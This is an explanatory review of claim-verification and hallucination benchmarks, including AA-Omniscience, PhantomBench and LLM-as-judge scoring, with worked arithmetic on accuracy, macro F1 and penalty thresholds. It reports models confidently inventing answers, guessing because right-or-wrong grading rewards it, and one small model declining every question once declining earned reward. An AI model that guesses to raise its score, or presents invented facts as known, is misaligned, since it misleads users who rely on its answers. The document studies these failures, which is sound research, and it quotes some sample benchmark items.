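# Hallucination and bias when language models judge facts: what claim-verification benchmarks show

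## How claims are verified and how errors are counted

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write replies to questions and instructions. These models sometimes state things that are false or that their sources do not support, but people still use them to check facts, including those in other models' output. Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a statement is true, or whether given evidence supports it. Researchers measure how well a model does this with benchmarks, which are sets of test items with official answers. A model's score depends on what evidence it receives, which answers it can choose from and how often each answer is correct, so the same model can score quite differently on two benchmarks.

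A test item consists of a claim, usually a single sentence, and an official verdict. Many benchmarks add evidence, such as a document or a set of search results, and *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 studies, makes evidence part of the definition of the task. In other tests the model sees only the claim and has to rely on what it learned in training. When the evidence must first be found, the work usually has two stages, as described in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026). A retriever picks the documents that seem most relevant to the claim, and a verifier then reads the claim and the documents and returns a verdict. Either stage can cause a wrong verdict. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with the ones that human annotators had marked as relevant,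 accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

A common scheme has three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used this scheme for 185,445 claims made from Wikipedia sentences. Some tests offer only "true" and "false", while the American fact-checking site PolitiFact rates statements on a six-point scale.

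Benchmarks need rules for choosing between verdicts. *VeriTrail* (2025) instructs annotators to mark a claim as supported if the articles state or strongly imply it, and as refuted if the articles contradict it. A claim is not refuted just because the articles do not mention it. For example, if the articles report that India has passed China in population but give no dates, a claim that depends on the date gets "insufficient evidence". *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims that reviewers make about scientific manuscripts, has a separate "partially supported" verdict. It applies, for example, when a reviewer writes that a method beats all its rivals but the manuscript shows that it beats most of them.

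Other benchmarks combine verdicts. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) label each statement either "attributable" to a document or "not attributable", so statements that the document contradicts and statements that it never mentions get the same label. Treating an unmentioned statement as contradicted therefore counts as an error only under the three-verdict scheme.

### Truth, support and whether to answer

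Discussions of automated fact-checking often conflate three questions: whether a claim is true, whether a particular document supports it, and whether the model should answer at all. Suppose, as an invented example, that the claim "The footbridge at Tarnbeck opened in 1931" is true. If the evidence supplied is a tourist leaflet that describes the bridge's ironwork but gives no date, the claim is true but unsupported, meaning that the evidence does not back it. A model that has neither the leaflet nor a search engine, and whose training text never mentioned Tarnbeck, should decline to answer. If the leaflet misprinted the year as 1913, the correct verdict in a test of support would be "refuted", even though the bridge opened in 1931.

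Suppose a claim gives the date of a bridge in Tarnbeck, and the leaflet used to check it gives no date. A model may still label the claim "supported" because it learned the correct date in training. The claim is true, but the label is wrong because the leaflet doesn't support it. This error matters to an editor checking whether a footnote supports its sentence, but not to a visitor who only wants the correct date.

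A model abstains when it declines to answer or give a verdict. Abstention resembles the verdict "not enough evidence", and a system's output often doesn't distinguish them, but the verdict describes the documents while abstention describes the model's behaviour. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined 34 claims that their system had labelled "not enough information" when the official verdict was "supported" or "refuted". For 33 of them, the model had been given the complete evidence. The model itself had abstained on 15 of these, and on the other 18 it had reached a verdict that automatic checks then overturned.

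One such claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but its verdict field read "supported". The checks found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". The final label therefore resulted from the error in the verdict field rather than from a lack of evidence.

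### Hallucination and bias

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the model's source does not support. Each benchmark counts a narrower version of this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but notes that others define them as output not grounded in the training data or the user's prompt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes the second view and counts output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the training data or the input. It treats correctness about the world as a separate matter, which it calls factuality.

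In one example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 replies that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021. This was false by the end of 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agreed with the model's training data. In another example, the user supplies a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they were held according to the document. The reply "Paris" is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. A definition that counts only falsehoods would reverse both judgements.

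Neither definition is easy to apply. Most developers do not publish their training data, so Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia pages and assume that the models were trained on those pages. Error counts also depend on the unit being counted. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) used model responses in which human annotators had marked every passage that the supplied context contradicted or failed to support. A response with even one marked passage counted as hallucinated, even if the passage was true. A long summary with one error therefore received the same score as a summary that was entirely invented.

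Bias is a pattern in a model's errors. A model with response bias favours one verdict, such as "false", whatever the claim. A model with source bias changes its verdict on a claim when only the claim's stated source changes. A model's accuracy may also vary with a claim's language, the place it is about and the genre of writing it comes from.

To show any of these biases, a researcher must compare either versions of the same claim that differ only in one irrelevant feature or groups of claims matched in difficulty. Suppose a model judges 90% of English claims correctly and 75% of Hindi claims. If the English claims are about capital cities and the Hindi claims are about municipal budgets, the gap is no evidence about language. Similarly, a model that makes more errors on true claims than on false ones may lean toward judging claims false, or the true claims may just have been harder.

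Changing a single feature of a claim can alter what it asserts. "The mayor said that the footbridge opened in 1931" is true if the mayor said so, even if the bridge opened in another year. When a claim contains words such as "said" or "according to", the system of Pavlíček and colleagues also checks whether the evidence establishes who spoke, what they said and when. A fair test of source bias has to make clear that the model should judge when the bridge opened rather than whether the mayor said so.

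Models also vary from one run to the next. Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same request twice for each of 293 claims, with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and 20 verdicts changed. For 11 claims, a right verdict became wrong or a wrong one became right, but overall accuracy barely moved because these changes nearly cancelled out. Other pairs of runs agreed exactly, and the researchers did not establish why these verdicts changed. If an experiment found that a new source label changed 20 of 293 verdicts, it would therefore provide very little evidence that the label had an effect, unless it also measured how many verdicts change when the label stays the same.

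### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches the official one. It is easy to understand, but it misleads when one verdict is much more common than the others. If a test has 90 false claims and 10 true ones, a model that answers "false" every time without reading anything has an accuracy of 90%.

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage by averaging the accuracy on each class, where a class is all the claims with the same official verdict. The model is right on all 90 false claims (100%) and none of the 10 true ones (0%), so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin would score on average.

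Macro F1 starts from two quantities for each verdict. Precision is the share of the model's "false" verdicts that are correct, here 90 out of 100, or 0.9. Recall is the share of the false claims that the model finds, here 90 out of 90, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.9 × 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.95

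The model never gives the verdict "true", so recall for that verdict is 0, and its F1 is also 0 by convention. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, (0.95 + 0) / 2, or about 0.47.

A second hypothetical model reads the claims and correctly classifies 72 of the 90 false ones and 8 of the 10 true ones, or 80% of each class.

| Measure | Always "false" | 80% correct in each class |
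|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Accuracy ranks the useless model first. Macro F1 and balanced accuracy both rank it last, but they differ on how good the second model is. The second model calls 18 false claims true, more than its 8 correct "true" verdicts, and this lowers its macro F1. On a test with 50 true and 50 false claims, the same model, judging equally well, would have a macro F1 of 0.80, while its balanced accuracy would not change. Macro F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks with different mixtures of verdicts.

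Real benchmarks come close to the invented one. Of the 100 claims that Pavlíček and colleagues drew from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, 66 are refuted, 21 are supported, 7 lack sufficient evidence and 6 have conflicting evidence. Their system reached an accuracy of 65.0%, one point less than if it had always answered "refuted". Its balanced accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 25% for always answering "refuted", so it could clearly tell some of the classes apart. But balanced accuracy gives each class a quarter of the weight, so a single claim in the class of six moves the score by about four points. Usmanova and colleagues warn that when classes are very uneven, accuracy and macro F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model. In their comparison, which of two leading systems ranked higher depended on the dataset and the measure.

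Benchmarks also need a rule for counting abstentions. If a model answers 75 of 100 questions, gets 60 of them right and declines the other 25, its accuracy is 60% of all questions or 80% of those it answered. Agnimo and colleagues leave abstentions out of their short-answer test. In their test on things that do not exist, abstaining is the correct response, and they count failures to abstain. Many benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring rewards guessing.

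### When models grade other models

Producing true statements and recognising them are related abilities. Kalai and colleagues quantify the relation for a base model, which has only learned to imitate its training text. They imagine a test with equal parts valid statements and random errors, and sort each statement as valid or not by the probability the model gives it. The model's error rate when generating statements is then at least about twice its error rate when sorting them, minus two corrections. The corrections are small if wrong statements far outnumber right ones (a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones) and if the model's probabilities are well calibrated in the sense the proof defines.

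Checking long answers by hand is slow, so researchers have a second model do it. In *HalluScan* (2026), for example, a judge model splits an answer into claims and marks each as supported or not, and the hallucination score is the share not marked as supported. Seo and colleagues point out that verifiers also serve as reward models, which score a model's output during training to make it more factual. A verifier that marks claims as supported too often would then reward some unsupported statements.

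Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what an imperfect judge does to a measured score. Call the true share of correct answers θ, the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer q₁, and the probability that it rejects an incorrect one q₀. The score that the judge reports is, on average,

(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

A judge that accepts every answer has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0 and gives every model a score of 100%. A more realistic judge might wrongly reject 10% of the correct answers and wrongly accept 30% of the incorrect ones. A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 84%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24. Anyone who knows the two error rates can recover the true accuracy by solving the formula for θ, but estimating those rates requires a sample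 of answers that people have also graded.

That correction works only if the error rates fit the model under test, and a judge may be harsher on one model's answers than on another's. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judge models look for hallucinations in the answers of two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. On the same 200 answers from one coach, IBM's Granite-4.2-30B flagged 4.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39%. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 21.5% of the other coach's answers, a difference of 17.5 percentage points. For the other four judges, the difference between the coaches was 1 to 3.5 points. No dental hygiene expert had graded the answers, so DeShong and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol had caught errors the other judges missed or raised false alarms.

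## Answering from memory: AA-Omniscience and the reward for guessing

A model that checks a claim without documents has to rely on what it remembers from training. Its verdict can be no better than the facts it recalls, and when it recalls none it should decline to answer. AA-Omniscience uses short factual questions to measure how much a model recalls and whether it declines when it doesn't know. The benchmark doesn't test verdicts on claims, but it shows how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one.

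Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics, fields that together account for 44% of US wages. In one question, the model must give the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

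### Questions and grading

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. It then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or that tested knowledge of one particular page. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

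Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. Low scores on AA-Omniscience therefore partly reflect this selection and do not estimate how often a model errs on the questions people usually ask. GPT-5 worded nearly all the questions, which might favour other models in its family. All the questions are in English, and many sources are American or British.

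The models get no documents and no search engine. They are told to reply with just the answer, or to say clearly that they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Every question has a correct answer, unlike in tests with questions about invented drugs or places.

A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The reference answer for coal coke is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply stating that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. They do not report how often it was wrong, so readers cannot correct the scores for its errors.

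The grading rules also settle some borderline cases. In one sample, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the reply counts as not attempted. In another sample, a model gives a software version number as 1.5 instead of 1.5.0 and is graded "incorrect", so that grade doesn't always mean the model made up its answer.

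### Two measures with different denominators

Call the number of correct answers c, incorrect answers i, partially correct answers p and declined questions a. The main measure, now called the net score, subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

It runs from −100 to 100, and declining a question neither adds nor subtracts anything. The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out of the denominator:

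Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 30.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Wrong answers among attempts | 10 / 70 | 14% |
| Hallucination rate | 10 / 40 | 25% |
| Net score | 60 − 10 | 50 |

All four figures describe the same ten mistakes. A reader who sees "hallucination rate: 25%" may conclude that a quarter of the model's answers are false, when the true figure is one in seven. The difference can be large. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These add up to 120% because the hallucination rate covers only the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 81% of those, or about 49% of all questions.

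The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If the model in the example learned ten of the facts it had declined to give, it would answer 70 questions correctly, answer 10 wrongly and decline 20. It would make no new false statements, but its hallucination rate would rise from 25% to 33%. Its net score would rise from 50 to 60.

A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. Only Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

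Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions, which implies a net score of about −6.

### The standings in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, at 8%.

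Fable 5.2's hallucination rate follows from its accuracy and net score. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model was wrong on about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be from 51% to 63%. Even at the low end, when Fable 5.2 doesn't give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not.

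The same arithmetic agrees with published figures for earlier models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the original version of the benchmark. The older Claude Fable 5 had 65.4% and 63.6%. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 was wrong on 23.8% of all questions and Fable 5 on 22.0%, which gives both a net score of 43.4 and matches the company's report that their scores were level. A hallucination rate of more than half for Fable 5.2 is also in line with those of its predecessors.

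The tests of these Claude models use a setting called fallback, in which a different Claude model answers requests that Anthropic's safety filters flag. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, fallback was used on about 8% of the tasks in its wider set of benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions. A small part of the leader's score may therefore come from another model's answers.

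The two rankings disagree because the net score gives credit for knowledge and the hallucination rate does not. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, so Gemini 4 Carbon can have scored 64 at most. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that puts its accuracy at no more than about 66%. For each 100 questions, the two models' results therefore look like this:

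| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 66 at most |
| Incorrect | about 12 | fewer than 5 |
| Declined or partially correct | about 9 | 32 or more |

Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more false ones. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.2, but a program that acts on unchecked answers might do better with Gemini 4 Carbon.

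A model can also have a low hallucination rate while answering very few questions correctly. If a small model answered 5% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 8%, it would answer 7.6% of all questions incorrectly. Its net score would be about −3, even though its hallucination rate would be among the lowest.

### What changed in version 1.1

Artificial Analysis replaced the original benchmark with version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version leaves out saturated questions, which have become too easy to show differences between the best models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions, half the original number. Most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed.

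In the earlier example, dropping 20 questions that the model answered correctly leaves 80, of which 40 are right, 10 wrong and 30 declined. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and the net score from 50 to 37.5. The hallucination rate stays at 25% because its denominator excludes correct answers.

Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the original set and Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the harder one, so the 24-point difference probably understates the improvement.

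Artificial Analysis released only 10% of the original questions, to keep the rest out of models' training data. A model trained on the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones. Across the 86 models tested when version 1.1 came out, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there is no sign of widespread contamination.

The company also uses the results in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks that ranks models by overall ability. The index leaves out the net score, but gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under this weighting, a model with high accuracy can lose points by correctly answering a question it would otherwise have declined. If Fable 5.2 did this for one more question per hundred, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from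 57% to 60%, and its contribution to the index would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00.

### Why guessing pays

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that models guess like this partly because most benchmarks reward guessing.

Suppose a model assigns probability p to its best answer being correct. Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for declining. The model's expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it declines, so answering is better whenever p is above 0. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

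Now suppose that a wrong answer costs k points. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is greater than zero when p > k / (1 + k). An examiner who wants models to answer only above some confidence t can set k / (1 + k) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

k = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (k) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 |
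| 3/4 | 3 |
| 9/10 | 9 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% confident. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might lower the penalty to half a point, which would reduce the threshold to one third. Either threshold would be low for a medical or legal question.

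The choice of penalty can also decide which model scores higher. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2's current answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. If Gemini 4 Carbon answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would be wrong on 1.6% and would score about 46. But a model told about the larger penalty might decline more often, so these figures do not predict either model's score on such a test.

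For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold and penalty. A model could then adjust its caution to match, and a single model could be the best at every threshold. When the instructions leave out the penalty, a cautious model does better than a bold one only if the scoring is strict. AA-Omniscience tells models that declining is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better.

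They also argue that adding more hallucination benchmarks will not be enough, because developers pay more attention to the main tests of ability. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and an admission of ignorance may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They would rather change the scoring of the established tests to penalize wrong answers, as some exams for people have done, including older versions of the SAT.

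### Why models make errors in the first place

Scoring may explain why a model guesses when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues also have a theory of why it produces false statements at all. The theory rests on the theorem described earlier, that a base model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting true statements from false ones, minus two corrections.

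The sorting rule accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong statements. Suppose half the statements in a test are valid ones from the training text and half are random wrong ones. If the rule accepts 10% of the wrong statements and rejects 30% of the valid ones, it is mistaken 20% of the time.

Each wrong statement that the rule accepts has a probability above 1/E. These make up 10% of all E wrong statements, so the model generates one of them at least 10% of the time.

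The rejected valid statements make up 30% of the training text, but the model gives each of them a low probability. If the model is well calibrated, then statements with low probabilities also make up about 30% of what it generates. At most V/E of this can be valid, because there are only V valid statements and each of the rejected ones has a probability of no more than 1/E. Almost all the rest must be wrong. Adding the two parts gives an error rate of at least 10% + 30% − V/E, or in general

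generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated in this sense.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can't tell a correct date from a wrong one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory implies that a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate relies on a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the facts that appear only once to estimate how many others don't appear at all.

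The theorem implies that a model whose probabilities sort true statements from false ones badly will also generate errors, but it doesn't guarantee that a model which sorts them well will generate only true statements. It applies to the model's internal probabilities rather than the verdicts the model writes out, so it does not predict scores on claim-verification benchmarks.

It also does not make hallucination inevitable. A program with a fixed database and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would not be calibrated to ordinary text, so δ would be large and the bound would permit an error rate of zero. Later training can also move a model away from calibration and towards saying "I don't know".

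### Objections to the argument about scoring

The survey of ten benchmarks shows how researchers score models, but not that the scoring causes the guessing. Developers worked with much the same popular benchmarks in 2025, yet Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% on AA-Omniscience and GPT-5 had 81%, so other training choices must matter a good deal.

The right penalty also depends on how much harm a false answer would do, which varies by use. Kalai and colleagues accept this and argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude. A date one day off counts the same as one a century off, and there is no category for a useful partial answer such as "sometime in autumn".

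Even when a model can look up facts it doesn't remember, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever a search finds nothing useful. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to work out what an abbreviation stands for.

A penalty for wrong answers only helps a model that can identify which of its answers are doubtful. If a model is right 47% of the time but can't identify which answers are right, it scores best at a 50% confidence threshold by declining every question.

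### Does different scoring change what models do?

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two small models with rewards for declining to answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, with "I don't know" added to the four options. Each model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, and the researchers varied the reward for declining.

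With a reward of r for declining, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2. A reward of −0.5 sets the threshold at 25%, which even a random guess among four options reaches. Neither model ever declined at that setting, as this would predict. A reward of 0.3 sets the threshold at 65%.

The larger model, Qwen-3-4B, gave these results on about 100 test questions:

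| Qwen-3-4B | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no option to decline | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Before training, with the option | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| After training with a reward of 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Training cut the model's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it also reduced the number of correct ones. The model had become more selective about what it answered rather than more knowledgeable. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 67.5% to 82%, so it was not declining questions at random.

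This change would look much larger on AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate than on its net score. The hallucination rate fell from 100% to about 20%. The net score rose only from 35 to about 38, and the untrained model already scored 38 when given the option to decline.

The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, started with 47% correct. It declined 78% of the questions when the reward for declining was 0, and all of them when the reward was 0.3. Declining every question is useless in practice, but it earns the most reward for a model that can't identify a group of answers that are more than 65% likely to be right.

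On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward alone did not teach Granite-3.3-2B to decline to answer. The untrained model had chosen "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, so training had almost no such answers to reward. The model began to decline only when Jha and colleagues first trained it on questions with some of the answers replaced by "I don't know". When they replaced a random 30% of the answers and then used a suitable reward, the model declined 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from about 50% to 26%, and correct ones from about 50% to 35%. When they instead replaced the answers to questions the untrained model had got wrong, the model declined 44% of the problems, but it answered only 21% correctly and 34% wrongly.

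These results support the claim that rewards affect how often a model guesses, at least for two small models on a small test. They don't show that changing public leaderboards would affect large laboratories the same way. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 26% in November 2025 to 4% in December 2026, while a widely followed ranking added a hallucination measure. But the questions also changed during that time, and developers had other reasons to reduce false answers.

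### Hallucination rates when the model has the document

A different leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, measures hallucination in summaries. Vectara gives each model an article from a private collection and asks for a summary. A detector called HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards (2025)*, a paper by researchers at Vectara and three universities, notes that models frequently contradict the text they are given or add information it doesn't support.

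The same researchers also built FaithJudge, a leaderboard that replaces the detector with a language model whose prompt includes examples annotated for hallucinations. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 6.65% on FaithJudge. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the benchmark, the model's rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which puts it above 78%. Part of this gap arises because FaithJudge's rate is a share of all the responses checked, while AA-Omniscience's is a share of only those that were not correct. But no model had an accuracy above 39% on AA-Omniscience at the time, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have answered at least 47% of all its questions wrongly, which is still about seven times its FaithJudge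 rate.

The rest of the gap reflects the difference between the tasks. A model that summarises an article has every fact it needs, while AA-Omniscience is designed to test recall of facts that few models remember. Vectara's leaderboard can also count a true fact as a hallucination if the article doesn't mention it, whereas AA-Omniscience would count the same fact as a correct answer. A low rate on Vectara's leaderboard is therefore useful to someone who wants a report summarised, but it is weak evidence of whether the same model will invent a date when it has no report to consult.

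## False premises and false beliefs in the prompt: PhantomBench and KaBLE

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, but people also ask chatbots about things that do not exist, or state a false belief and then ask about it. Two benchmarks test how models respond to such prompts. PhantomBench contains questions about invented terms and events, and a model makes an error when it describes them as real. Some KaBLE prompts state that a person believes something false and then ask whether that person believes it. The correct answer is yes, so a model makes an error when it disputes the belief instead of confirming that the person holds it.

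### How PhantomBench invents its terms

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented plausible-sounding names by combining pieces of real ones. For technical terms, their program can blend two words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule", into "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, it joins a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a distinctive word from another name, such as "Wagner".

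The researchers searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any name that appeared there. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. They then removed some of the names that shared a pattern, which left 62,411. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are names of events, places and works.

A name missing from Dolma may still be real, partly because the collection ends in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to Google Search, flagged 4.6% of a sample of 2,260 names as real. When Jung and Gonen excluded these names, no recalculated rate changed by more than 1.2 percentage points.

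A new name can also make sense, as "levamisole dermatitis" does in the benchmark. Levamisole is a real drug, so a model could reasonably explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. The scoring counts that explanation as a hallucination unless the model adds that it is guessing or that the term may not exist. This problem mostly affects questions about meaning, because nobody can work out a date or a place from the parts of a name.

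### What counts as a hallucination

The benchmark has four main kinds of question. One asks whether the thing exists ("Does the term 'X' actually exist?"). The other three presume that it exists and ask what it means, when it originated or happened, and where.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the model abstained in each reply, meaning that it expressed doubt, asked for more context or suggested that the user meant a different term. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that do none of these. On a sample of 120 replies, the judge agreed with four human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

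PhantomBench's hallucination rate covers every question, because no description of an invented thing can be correct, whereas AA-Omniscience's rate leaves out correct answers. A model that declined every PhantomBench question would score a perfect 0%.

An abstention can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false or invented claims in 11 of them. One response from Qwen 3 8B disclaimed knowledge of any well-documented "Delta Air train crash", but then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a plane in Atlanta in 2017.

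### Results for 23 models

Six small open-weight models answered questions about all 62,411 names. On average, they hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning. Gemma 3 12B raises both averages a great deal. It hallucinated on 86.7% of the questions about meaning, and without it the average for meaning would be about 23%. Jung and Gonen cite the 86.7% rate in their abstract to show how high the averages can go, but it covers only one model and one kind of question. Across all four kinds, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73.3% of questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%.

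The other 17 models answered questions about smaller samples. These are some of the rates for a sample of 1,060 invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
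| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that even frontier models often fail to abstain, but the only proprietary models they tested were four from Google's Gemini family, and Google has since released Gemini 4. Their results do show that a newer model can be worse, since Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated more than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all three kinds of question that presume the thing asked about exists.

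Larger models were not reliably better either. Llama 3 70B hallucinated on 51% of the questions about what terms mean, about twice the rate of the 8B version. Extra training on medical or legal text had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B hallucinated 47% of the time on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. But the legal model SaulLM 7B hallucinated 90% of the time on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general version of Mistral 7B.

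### Does presuming existence cause the error?

Gemini 3.6 Flash treated invented terms as real 6% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 42% of the time when asked what they meant. The model can therefore identify many of these terms as doubtful, but it often fails to flag them unless asked whether they exist.

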